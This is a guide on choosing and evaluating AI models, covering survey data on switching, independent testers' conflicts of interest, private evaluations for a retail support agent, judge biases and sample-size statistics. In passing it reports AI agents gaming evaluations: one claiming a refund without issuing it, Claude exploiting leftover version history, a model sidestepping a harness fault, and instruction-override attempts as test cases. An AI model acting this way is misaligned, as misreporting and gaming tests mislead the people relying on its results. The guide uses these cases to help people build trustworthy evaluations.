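A company that already uses a model has to consider the work of switching. A developer can change the model's name in one line of code, but the rest of the application may depend on how the old model behaved.

VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and Marshall (2026) reports the results in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*. Of the respondents, 47% said that their company had replaced the model in a working product during the past year. Among those:

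- 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none.
- 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better.
- 45% said either that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model.

The results give a rough idea of the risk, although readers of a technology site aren't a representative sample and the survey didn't ask which companies had tested the new model first. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told Marshall that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results.

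Suppose a company is about to switch models because a new one has a higher published score. The switch would take $20,000 of engineering and has a 45% chance of going badly. Rerunning an existing test costs $3,000 and would catch two-thirds of the bad switches in advance. The test then has a 30% chance of saving $20,000, so it is worth $6,000, twice its cost. This calculation doesn't depend on yearly spending, so a company with a small model bill but a complicated application may have a good reason to test before a switch, even if testing wasn't worthwhile when it first chose a model.

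### Independent testers and their income

A buyer who doesn't want to run tests can use results from an organisation that doesn't make the models. This removes some of the problems with release charts, because the organisation runs every model under its own rules and has no model to sell. But testers differ in what they keep private and how they make money.

| Tester | What it runs | What it keeps private | Known ties to companies it tests |
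|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | A nine-test index | Tests with 60% of the index's weight | Not clear |
| Vals AI | All the evaluations it publishes, many on tests it wrote | Some test sets, including its web search tasks | Four search companies are "partners" in the index that ranks them |
| Epoch AI | Tests including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond | Most of FrontierMath, though OpenAI can see much of it | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath |
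| Arena | Users' votes on anonymous answers | Results for unreleased models | AI labs buy its evaluations |

A private test is less likely to leak, but the tester may still be biased. Vals AI says it gives every search company the same settings and changes only the search tool, which is a sensible design. Its partners may still have influenced which tasks count as realistic, whether or not they paid. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are both businesses, so a buyer who relies heavily on either should ask whether the labs are among its customers.

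Independent testers can also disagree without being biased, because they measure different things. Vals AI's index, which concentrates on work such as finance and software, puts Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at 65.8% to 63.1%. Epoch AI's index ranks Astra higher because of Astra's strength in mathematics.

Arena's finances are the best documented. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and in September 2025 introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives labs and other companies detailed analyses based on votes by Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had brought Arena to $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, and Arena's customers pay for what they use, so the total for the year could be quite different.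 *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

### Can a tester rank its own customers?

Arena's funding may create a conflict of interest, as the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* suggests. Felicis, an Arena investor, says the world's leading model developers use Arena's paid evaluation service. A lab unhappy with its rank could buy fewer evaluations.

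Arena could favour its customers without altering any votes. It could add a category in which a big customer does well, write its rules on private testing to suit companies that test many variants, or be slow to investigate a suspicious result. Each decision would be easy to justify, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether money had influenced it.

Arena's defence is that it depends on being trusted. LMArena has promised to always be neutral and open. In its October funding announcement, reported in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the company argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* adds a commercial reason to believe Arena will stay neutral. Surge AI and Mercor publish benchmarks to help sell other services, but Arena's main asset is its leaderboard. If buyers stopped trusting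 it, labs would have little reason to care about their rank or pay for help improving it.

This argument is reasonable, but it has failed elsewhere. Credit-rating agencies also depended on their reputations, and the banks that issued mortgage securities paid them for ratings. The agencies still gave top grades to many securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Concern for its reputation restrains a tester only if outsiders can discover bias fairly quickly and losing their trust would cost the tester more than losing a large customer.

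Outsiders can check Arena more easily than investors could check mortgage securities, because anyone can try a released model. Arena's open criticism of Meta over Llama 4 also counts in its favour. But Arena spoke out in April 2025, five months before it began selling evaluations, so the criticism is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a large customer today.

Buyers can check a ranking by comparing it with results from testers who have different sources of income. In Arena's new ranking of how well models stick to what users asked for, several OpenAI models are near the top, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is sixth and Claude Fable is ninth. Arena sells evaluations to labs, so a buyer might wonder whether that affected the order. But OpenAI's models also did better than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests of cheating by AI agents, which measure something similar. The buyer would have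 had more reason for suspicion if Arena's order had been very different from other testers' results.

### When published scores are enough

Published scores work well for making a shortlist. They are usually inflated by no more than about eight points, so a cautious buyer can keep every model within eight points of the leader on a benchmark that resembles their work. On Vals AI's index in early October 2026, a buyer using this rule would have kept Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but dropped Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which was almost 11 points behind Argon.

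A company that spends little and can easily correct mistakes may not need to go any further. If it spends $20,000 a year and a better choice would save 15%, choosing the wrong model from the shortlist of five costs it $3,000 a year. It can take the cheapest, try it on a few real tasks and keep it unless something goes wrong.

A large gap in scores can also settle the choice between models, if the benchmark is close to the buyer's work. Gemini 4 Argon leads MiniMax-M3 by 32 points on the same index, which is far too much for contamination or luck to explain. A buyer would have good reason to consider MiniMax-M3 for that kind of work only if it were far cheaper or the company needed to run the model on its own computers.

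Published scores are a poor basis for the final choice when mistakes would be serious or the work is unlike any benchmark. Artificial Analysis' index consists mainly of text in English, so Amsterdam can't use it to find out which model writes the clearest letters in Dutch. The city could still use the index to rule out weak models, but it would have to compare the rest on its own letters.

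## How to build a private evaluation

Suppose an online retailer of lamps and furniture wants an AI model to answer its customers' support requests. The model will work as an agent, which means that besides writing replies, it can use software tools to look up orders, check a customer's identity, read the returns policy, issue refunds and hand a conversation to a member of staff. The retailer uses model A today and is considering model B, a newer model from another company with higher published scores. To choose between them, the retailer builds a private evaluation, an unpublished test made from its own tasks.

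### The decision

The retailer should first write down what result would change its mind. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* also puts the success criteria before any data. The rule might be to switch from A to B if B passes at least three percentage points more cases, costs no more per request and issues no more improper refunds. The three-point margin is there because switching takes engineering time.

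A team that sets its rule for choosing a model after seeing the results can usually find some measure on which its favourite wins. That is selective reporting, even if only colleagues read the report. Setting the rule first can also save work. If nobody would reject a model for sounding too formal, the team doesn't need to grade formality.

### Which requests to include

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, and suggests looking for them in the bug tracker and support queue. This works well for improving an agent, but it is a poor way to compare two models. If a retailer has been using model A, its past failures are all A's. Even if model B is no better overall, it will probably do better on requests chosen because A got them wrong. For a fair comparison, the retailer should draw cases from all requests, including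 those that A handled well.

A purely random sample would consist mostly of people asking where their order is. The retailer can instead sample each type of request separately, take extra cases of the types where mistakes are expensive, and weight the results by each type's share of real traffic. Suppose it tests 200 requests and gets these results:

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Cases | Model A passes | Model B passes |
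|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 50 | 96% | 92% |
| Returns and refunds | 30% | 100 | 78% | 86% |
| Complaints and unusual requests | 10% | 50 | 60% | 70% |
| **All cases, unweighted** | | 200 | **78%** | **83.5%** |
| **Weighted by traffic** | | | **87%** | **88%** |

B leads by 5.5 points if every case counts equally but by only one point on the retailer's actual mix of requests. By its own rule, the retailer should keep A. If a mishandled refund costs much more than a wrong delivery date, the retailer could weight cases by cost instead, as long as it chooses the weights before seeing the results.

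Each type should include both easy and hard requests. The number of messages staff needed to resolve a request is a reasonable measure of difficulty. Measuring difficulty by whether model A failed would bring back the bias against A.

Some cases are too rare to appear in a small sample, so the retailer should add them and report them separately. OpenAI suggests messages with typos, messages in other languages, one-word messages such as "returns", two questions in one message, and attempts to make the model ignore its instructions.

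The test also needs requests the model should turn down. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that called for a search and questions Claude should answer from memory, because testing only the first kind could produce a model that searches for almost everything. Likewise, if every refund request in the retailer's test deserved a refund, a model that refunded everyone would get full marks.

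Each case needs the customer's message, its date, the order as it stood that day and the policy then in force. The retailer should replace names, addresses and card details with invented ones.

### What counts as a pass

Before writing any criteria, someone should read a few dozen old conversations and sort the failures into kinds. Otherwise, the team tends to test for mistakes it imagines rather than those the agent makes. In Laurie Voss's workshop at AI Engineer Europe 2026, participants read and categorised an agent's failures before writing tests for them.

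Take a case in which an angry customer writes that a $64 lamp arrived cracked and asks for their money back. The policy allows refunds of up to $100 without a manager's approval within 30 days. The model passes if:

- it checked the customer's identity before issuing the refund;
- the order database shows one refund of $64 to the original card;
- the support ticket is closed;
- the reply explains correctly what will happen next and promises nothing that the policy rules out.

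The second criterion requires checking the database because an agent can tell a customer that their refund is on its way without having issued one.

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends checking some intermediate steps, such as whether an agent asked about today's weather ran a web search instead of guessing. A test can follow both pieces of advice by requiring a step only when skipping it would itself be a failure. The identity check should be required, because a refund to an impostor is a mistake even if the amount is right. But the model can read the policy either before or after looking up the order.

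Two experts who apply good criteria independently reach the same verdict. Suppose two of the retailer's support staff grade a refund request made 32 days after purchase and 28 days after delivery. If one would approve the refund and the other wouldn't, the policy is ambiguous. The retailer must decide what the policy means and say so in the models' instructions. Someone should also write a reference solution for each case and run it through the graders to check that a correct answer can pass.

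Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial scores help a team find where an agent goes wrong. When making the decision, however, the retailer should count only full passes, because a customer who doesn't get a refund will write again.

### Program checks, people and model judges

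| Grader | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | Refund amount, ticket status, whether the identity check came first | Can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Person | Whether an explanation is correct and clear, and disputed cases | Slow and expensive, and people disagree |
| Model judge | The same questions as a person, for thousands of replies | Makes errors and has biases that only human labels can reveal |

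Anthropic recommends grading with programs wherever possible, with model judges where programs can't do the job, and with people mainly to validate the other two. In the lamp case, a program can check the first three criteria, so a person or a model has to judge only the quality of the explanation.

Model judges are popular because they are cheap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments across five models released in 2026. At two minutes per reply, a person would need 33 hours to judge 1,000 replies.

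A judge does better with a narrow question. OpenAI recommends asking the judge to pass or fail an answer, or to pick the better of two, and having it reason first. Anthropic suggests a separate request for each criterion, with "Unknown" as a permitted answer so that the judge doesn't have to guess. For the retailer, "Does the reply state the correct refund date?" is a better question than "Is this a good reply?"

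### Judge biases

The best-known bias of model judges, favoring an answer because it comes first or second, has almost disappeared from recent models. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 21%, beyond what chance would explain. Both models date from before 2025. None of the five 2026 models changed more than 6%. The retailer can avoid the problem by having the judge grade one reply at a time.

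OpenAI repeats the common warning that judges prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found this preference in most of the five models it tested, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave a good answer a lower score once it was padded. A team therefore needs to find out whether its own judge favors longer or shorter answers before it can correct for length.

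Tone still affects the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of answers to maths and science questions in which both answers were correct but one was clearer. They then padded one answer or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The 2026 judges picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time before these changes and 77% to 84% of the time after them. Some of the drop may be justified, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. But support replies often contain apologies, so the retailer has reason to check whether its judge's scores depend on the apology or on the refund.

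A developer can run a small experiment to test whether apologies affect its judge's verdicts. Staff take 100 replies, add an apology to each without changing the facts, and have the judge grade both versions. They also have the judge grade the originals again, because its verdicts can vary between runs. If 12 verdicts change after the apology and 4 change on the plain repeat, the apology accounts for about 8 changed verdicts per 100 replies.

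Judges may also favour their own writing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) estimates the effect at 10% to 25%, a rough range that mixes reported and expected values. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the effect in judges that grade answers about images, while *Judging the Judges* found that it varied between models. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a company that makes neither A nor B, and to remove any mention of which model wrote the reply.

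Developers can break this rule by accident. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free framework for running evaluations, the built-in model grader uses the model under test unless the developer names another, so A and B would each mark their own replies.

A second judge offers only limited protection against the first judge's mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. These were more biased than the 2026 language models, but both groups tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Two judges that agree may be making the same mistake, so the retailer still needs human verdicts to compare them with.

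### Checking a judge against human labels

To find out how often the judge is wrong, staff grade a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names. Two numbers then describe the judge:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good replies that the judge passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of bad replies that the judge fails.

A judge's raw rate of agreement with staff can be misleading. If 81% of replies are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with staff 81% of the time. It would catch none of the bad replies (a specificity of zero), yet still reach the agreement of over 80% between strong judges and people that OpenAI cites as a sign of quality.

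The judge passes most of the good replies and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to allow for errors in medical tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges:

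true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 passes 80% of a model's replies. The true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.80, or 81.25%. To check this, imagine 1,600 replies, 1,300 of them good. The judge passes 1,235 of the good replies and 45 of the 300 bad ones. That is 1,280 in total, or 80% of 1,600.

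The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With the same judge, an observed rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 43.75%, and an observed rate of 90% to a true rate of 93.75%. The judge overstates the scores of weak models, understates those of strong models, and shrinks every gap between models by a fifth.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides any error in the observed rate by this number, so a one-point error becomes 1.25 points when the denominator is 0.8 and 5 points when it is 0.2. Real judges can be that poor. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Google's Gemma 4 31B grade answers to biology questions, and the denominator was 0.18 for one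 model's answers and 0.53 for another's.

That difference between models can make the worse one look better. Suppose the judge passes 80% of one model's replies and 82% of another's, and the retailer measured the judge's error rates only on the first model. The correction then gives 81.25% and 83.75%, so the second model seems to lead by 2.5 points. But if the second model's wrong answers sound more convincing, the judge's specificity on them might be only 0.70. The second model's true pass rate would then be (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 80%, and the first model would be better. In Fiedler's biology test, using one set of error rates for two models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Staff should therefore label replies from every candidate.

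If staff have labelled 200 replies from one model, they can report the share they passed without using a judge. With the error rates in the 81.25% example, the corrected score is more precise than that share only if the judge grades more than about 900 further replies. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and for all seven, human grading alone would have been more precise than the corrected score for the same number of labels. On an easier benchmark, the corrected score from a small judge was more precise than human grading alone.

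A method called PPI++ uses both kinds of verdict, and it held up better than the correction in Fiedler's simulations:

pass rate = staff's rate on labelled replies + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on labelled replies)

Here λ is larger when the judge tracks the staff more closely. If staff pass 79% of the labelled replies, the judge passes 78% of those and 80% of the rest, and λ is 0.7, the estimate is 80.4%. If the judge is useless, λ is about zero and the estimate is about the same as the staff's pass rate.

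For a test of 200 cases, the retailer should check everything it can with code and have staff grade the explanations. A model judge becomes worthwhile when the retailer wants to grade thousands of replies or rerun the test after every prompt change.

### The harness

The test should run the same agent that customers will use, with the same instructions, tools and limits, and change only the model. Inspect divides a test into a dataset, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. The retailer's solver would be its own support agent. Inspect can also cap the messages, tokens, time and money spent on each case, and it logs every run for people to read.

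The tools should act on a copy of the order database, and the harness should restore that copy before each case. Otherwise, model A's refund for the cracked lamp will still be in the database when model B runs, and B will fail the case for correctly refusing to issue a second refund. Data left over from earlier runs can also help a model. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

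Most support requests take several messages to resolve, so a test often needs a second model to play the customer. That model should have the same instructions for every candidate, including what the customer knows and when they will give up. If possible, it should come from a company that makes none of the candidates.

The retailer should run both models on the same days and record the exact versions and settings. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran their small benchmark daily in the second half of August 2026 and found that the top three models often swapped places. Some of this movement was probably luck, but companies do change models after release. If the retailer tested A in June and B in September, it couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the choice of model or the test dates.

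A company should keep its test cases and graders in its own files, because a hosted service can shut down. OpenAI made its hosted evaluation service read-only and set its shutdown for 30 November 2026. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, which is enough time to test a replacement only if the company still has its cases and graders.

### Development and final sets

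Picking the best of many prompts inflates a developer's score, just as picking the best model variant inflates a lab's. If the retailer tries 20 equally good versions of its instructions on 100 cases, with a true pass rate of 80%, the highest score will be about 7 points too high if chance affects each version's score independently. Using the same cases for every version reduces the inflation, but it could still exceed the three-point lead that the retailer's rule requires.

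The remedy is to divide the cases before any tuning starts. The retailer might put 100 requests in a development set, which the team can run and read as often as it likes, and 200 in a final set, which it runs only after the instructions are settled. The two sets should have the same mix of request types. Requests about the same incident, such as 30 customers complaining about one late delivery, should all go into the same set so that the team doesn't tune the instructions on near-copies of requests in the final set.

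Each model should get the same amount of tuning. The retailer has probably spent months adjusting its instructions to suit A, and B may do badly with them because of problems that could be fixed in an afternoon. A fair rule would give each model, say, ten rounds of changes on the development set. Release charts can be unfair in the same way if the developer has done more tuning for its own model than for the others.

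If B loses on the final set and the team then improves B's instructions and runs it again, the final set has become a development set. The second score may be accurate, but the team needs new cases to confirm it. Hiding small changes in the score, as the Ladder does for competitions, slows overfitting to the reused set but doesn't stop it.

### Reading failures and repairing cases

A low score can result from a weak model or a flawed test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce scientific results. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

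High scores need checking too. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Anthropic engineer Buleandra was about to report a large improvement in a new model. The transcripts showed that the model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

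When staff read a failure, they can ask whether an experienced colleague with the same instructions and tools would have passed. If not, the case is broken. The first cases to suspect are those that every model fails on every attempt. A model can also fail because it found a better solution than the test's author expected. Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The retailer would have to decide whether it wants an agent that finds loopholes in its returns policy, and write the criterion to match.

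Repairs can introduce bias, because a team that hopes to switch to B will look harder for excuses when B fails. To prevent this, staff should read equal numbers of A's and B's results with the model names removed, including some passes, and regrade both models after every repair. They should also keep a list of changes, so that whoever makes the decision knows if, for example, removing six cases turned a loss for B into a win.

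Most of this reading should happen on the development set. Someone who doesn't write the agent's instructions can check the final set for broken cases. After the decision, the team can read the whole final set, move its cases into the development set and collect new ones for next time. Cases that every model passes are still useful as regression tests, which show whether a later change has broken something that used to work.

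### Keeping the test private

Every time the retailer runs its test, it sends the questions to the companies that make the models. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that this makes AI tests harder to protect than school exams. A student remembers a few questions, but a provider can log all of them and might later train on them.

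The contract should state whether the provider trains on customers' data, how long it keeps requests and who can read them. The terms can differ between products from the same company. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* warned that its hosted evaluation service retained data even for customers with a zero-data-retention policy.

The answers need more protection than the questions. The two candidate models can be tested without them, but a model judge receives them in the pass criteria with each reply. If the judge runs on another company's servers, that company gets the whole test. The retailer can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on its own computers or by having staff apply those criteria instead.

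The people who write the agent's instructions should have access only to the development set. Two or three other employees can hold the final set and report scores without showing the cases. Nobody should paste final cases into a public chatbot or a shared document, or leave them in a folder that a coding agent can search.

Regularly replacing part of the test limits the damage from a leak. The retailer could swap a quarter of its final cases for recent requests every three months, which would also keep the test current with new products and policies. Scores from before and after a swap aren't directly comparable, so the retailer should also run its current model on the new set. It should never publish the answers, even for retired cases, if similar requests remain in the test.

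A lab is unlikely to cheat deliberately on a retailer's private test, since it has little to gain from one shop's support requests. The retailer's own team is much more likely to spoil the test by tuning on it. The strongest reason to keep the test cases secret may be that they come from real customers.

Secrecy also means fewer people can spot mistakes. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could read them. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring thresholds private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

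Economic theory and five case studies support the proposal, though none of the examples fully matches it. It still suits a company well. The retailer can tell managers and suppliers how it sampled the requests, what counts as a pass, how often the judge makes mistakes and how many cases there are. A supplier who thinks the test is unfair can then object to the method without seeing the questions. But publishing the methods won't reveal errors in the answer key, so someone who didn't write the cases should audit them.

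### Informal trials and live tests

Many teams would say they don't need a private evaluation, because they can try a model for an afternoon or give it to customers and watch what happens.

An afternoon's trial is a good way to reject a model that is obviously too slow, rude or unable to use the tools. Anthropic at first developed its coding product, Claude Code, using feedback from employees and users, and added formal tests later. Informal trials often miss rare mistakes. If a model issues an improper refund in 2% of conversations, someone who tries 20 conversations has a 33% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 98% for a test of 200. The tester also usually knows which model is answering and may hope that the new one is better. OpenAI advises against relying on the impression that "it seems like it's working".

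An A/B test, which randomly sends some customers to model A and others to model B, has two advantages over any private test. It uses current requests, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the private test, and it measures what the retailer ultimately cares about, such as how many customers have to write again. Anthropic notes that such tests take days or weeks, need enough traffic and reveal little about why one version did better.

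Live tests also expose customers to the model's mistakes, some of which please them. If B refunds people who aren't entitled to a refund, satisfaction will rise and repeat messages will fall, so B will win the A/B test while it costs the retailer money. A private test that includes requests the model should refuse would catch this before launch. Few customers leave complaints or thumbs-down ratings, and these also miss the mistakes that please customers.

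A company with a lot of traffic could reasonably go straight to an A/B test if mistakes would be minor and reversible. That might be true of a model that recommends lamps, but not of one that can issue refunds. For support, the retailer should use an informal trial to drop clearly unsuitable models, the private test to choose among the rest, and then an A/B test on perhaps 5% of requests to find problems the private test missed. It can add each new kind of failure to the development set as a case.

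## How many test cases are needed and what they cost

Suppose model A passes 80% of a company's test cases and model B passes 84%. How strongly this suggests that B is better depends mostly on the number of cases, and partly on whether both models were tested on the same ones.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

If each model had its own 200 cases, the uncertainty in both scores adds up:

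standard error of the difference = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 3.8 points

A four-point lead with a standard error of 3.8 points could easily be luck.

The company learns more by giving both models the same 200 cases, because an unusually hard batch then lowers both scores. Cases that both models pass, or both fail, can't favour either one. Suppose the models disagree on 12% of the cases, with B winning 8% and A winning 4%. The variance per case is the disagreement rate minus the square of the lead:

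standard error of the difference = √((0.12 − 0.04²) / 200) = 2.4 points

Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible because it adds precision at no extra cost. Readers of a release chart can't make the comparison because the chart shows only total scores.

Even so, 200 cases aren't many. B won 16 of the 24 disagreements, and 24 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. Statisticians call this figure a p-value and usually want it below 5%.

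To plan a test, a company can decide in advance how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, the test should find a difference between two equal models only 5% of the time, and should detect a real four-point lead 80% of the time (its "power"). The measured lead must then exceed 1.96 standard errors to count, and the true lead must be another 0.84 standard errors higher to clear that bar four times out of five. Together that makes 2.8 standard errors, so

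cases needed = 2.8² × variance per case / lead²

With separate cases, the variance is 0.16 + 0.1344 = 0.2944, and each model needs about 1,440 cases. With shared cases it is 0.1184, and about 580 are enough. The number grows quickly as the lead shrinks:

| True lead | Models disagree on 12% of cases | Models disagree on 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 140 | 240 |
| 4 points | 580 | 970 |
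| 2 points | 2,340 | 3,910 |

A trial run of 50 to 100 cases gives a rough estimate of the disagreement rate. In Miller's example, which uses invented but plausible inputs, detecting a three-point lead takes 969 questions.

Many buyers can accept less certainty than this. If B is really four points better, it will score higher on 200 shared cases about 95% of the time, although the lead will be statistically significant only about 38% of the time. A company that has no model yet can pick the leader, but one that has to pay to switch needs a minimum lead, such as the retailer's three points. With 200 cases and 12% disagreement, the retailer would switch to an equally good model about one time in eight, and to a model that is six points better about nine times in ten.

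### Related cases

These calculations treat every case as independent. Thirty complaints about the same late delivery are closer to one case than to thirty, because a model that misunderstands the first will probably misunderstand the rest. If a test takes m cases from each source, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Suppose the retailer's 200 requests come from 40 incidents, five from each, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 3, so the 200 requests are worth about 67 independent ones.

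Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing problems from fewer sources affects the spread of scores, using maths problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when 10 templates supplied 10 problems each. Coding tasks from the same software project have much less in common than problems from the same template. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random.

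A test with very few sources can't show how much the sources differ. Qiu found that results from earlier systems on the same benchmark can provide this information, and that three earlier systems were nearly as useful as ten. The retailer can solve the problem more easily by using one request per incident.

### Small samples and several candidates

The usual 95% confidence interval, the measured pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow for small tests. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), it contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with fewer. It fails completely when a model passes every case, because the calculated standard error is then zero. A score of 20 out of 20 would imply that the true pass rate is certainly 100%.

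Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian one. If a model passes 20 out of 20 tests, both intervals for its true pass rate run from 84% to about 100%. The same method applies to rare mistakes, so if a model issues no improper refunds in 200 conversations, its true rate of improper refunds could still be as high as 1.9%.

Reported margins may often be too narrow for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing in which typical evaluation pipelines reported standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error were 50% too small, a team would need four times as many cases as it thought.

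Testing more models also creates more chances for a lucky result. Five models make ten pairs. If all five are equally good, the chance that at least one pair shows a "significant" difference is about 29%, compared with 5% for a single pair. The *evalci* library can correct for this with Holm's method, which sorts the ten p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. An 80% chance of detecting a four-point lead at the 0.05/10 threshold requires about 985 shared cases, instead of 580 at 0.05. A buyer who only compares each candidate with the current model has four comparisons to correct for, not ten.

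### Repeated runs

A model can pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 15 customer-service tasks with identical settings. The model passed 11 tasks the first time and 13 the second, even though the temperature, which controls how random its output is, was set to zero.

Running each case several times averages out this noise, but not the luck of which cases are in the test. If V is the variance of the pass probability from case to case, S the average variance between runs of one case, and K the number of runs, then

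variance of the score = (V + S/K) / number of cases

In Miller's example, pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the variance between runs of the same case (S) twice the variance between cases (V). Running each case twice cuts the score's variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds. Adding cases reduces the contributions of both S and V, so 200 cases run once always give a more precise score than 100 similar cases run twice.

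Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller shows that it can turn a case with a 60% chance of success into a certain pass and one with a 40% chance into a certain failure. This moves the noise from S to V, which repeated runs can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples.

### Passing once and passing every time

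Repeated runs can also show how consistent a model is, which an average does not show. Suppose a model passes five of six runs of one case. Its average is 83%, but four runs picked at random from the six will all be passes only a third of the time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a benchmark around this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From those runs, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

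| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on every try. Opus trails Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and by 29.4 points on the second. Part of Opus's deficit comes from refusals, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

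If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. When one of the top 12 models failed any of the four variants in a family, it usually failed only one. A test with a single example of each type of request would miss many of these failures.

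The best models failed 2% to 4% of these questions, not the 14% that the 86% might suggest. Their failure rate on everyday questions is probably even lower, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in their test panel had got wrong. People answered the original question from each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

For the retailer, the single-try rate predicts how many customers will get a bad answer. The stricter measure is more useful for deciding which kinds of request the model can handle unsupervised. If the model passes every variant of an address change on every run, staff can probably stop checking address changes. If it passes 15 of 16, they should find out why it failed the other one.

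### When more cases stop helping

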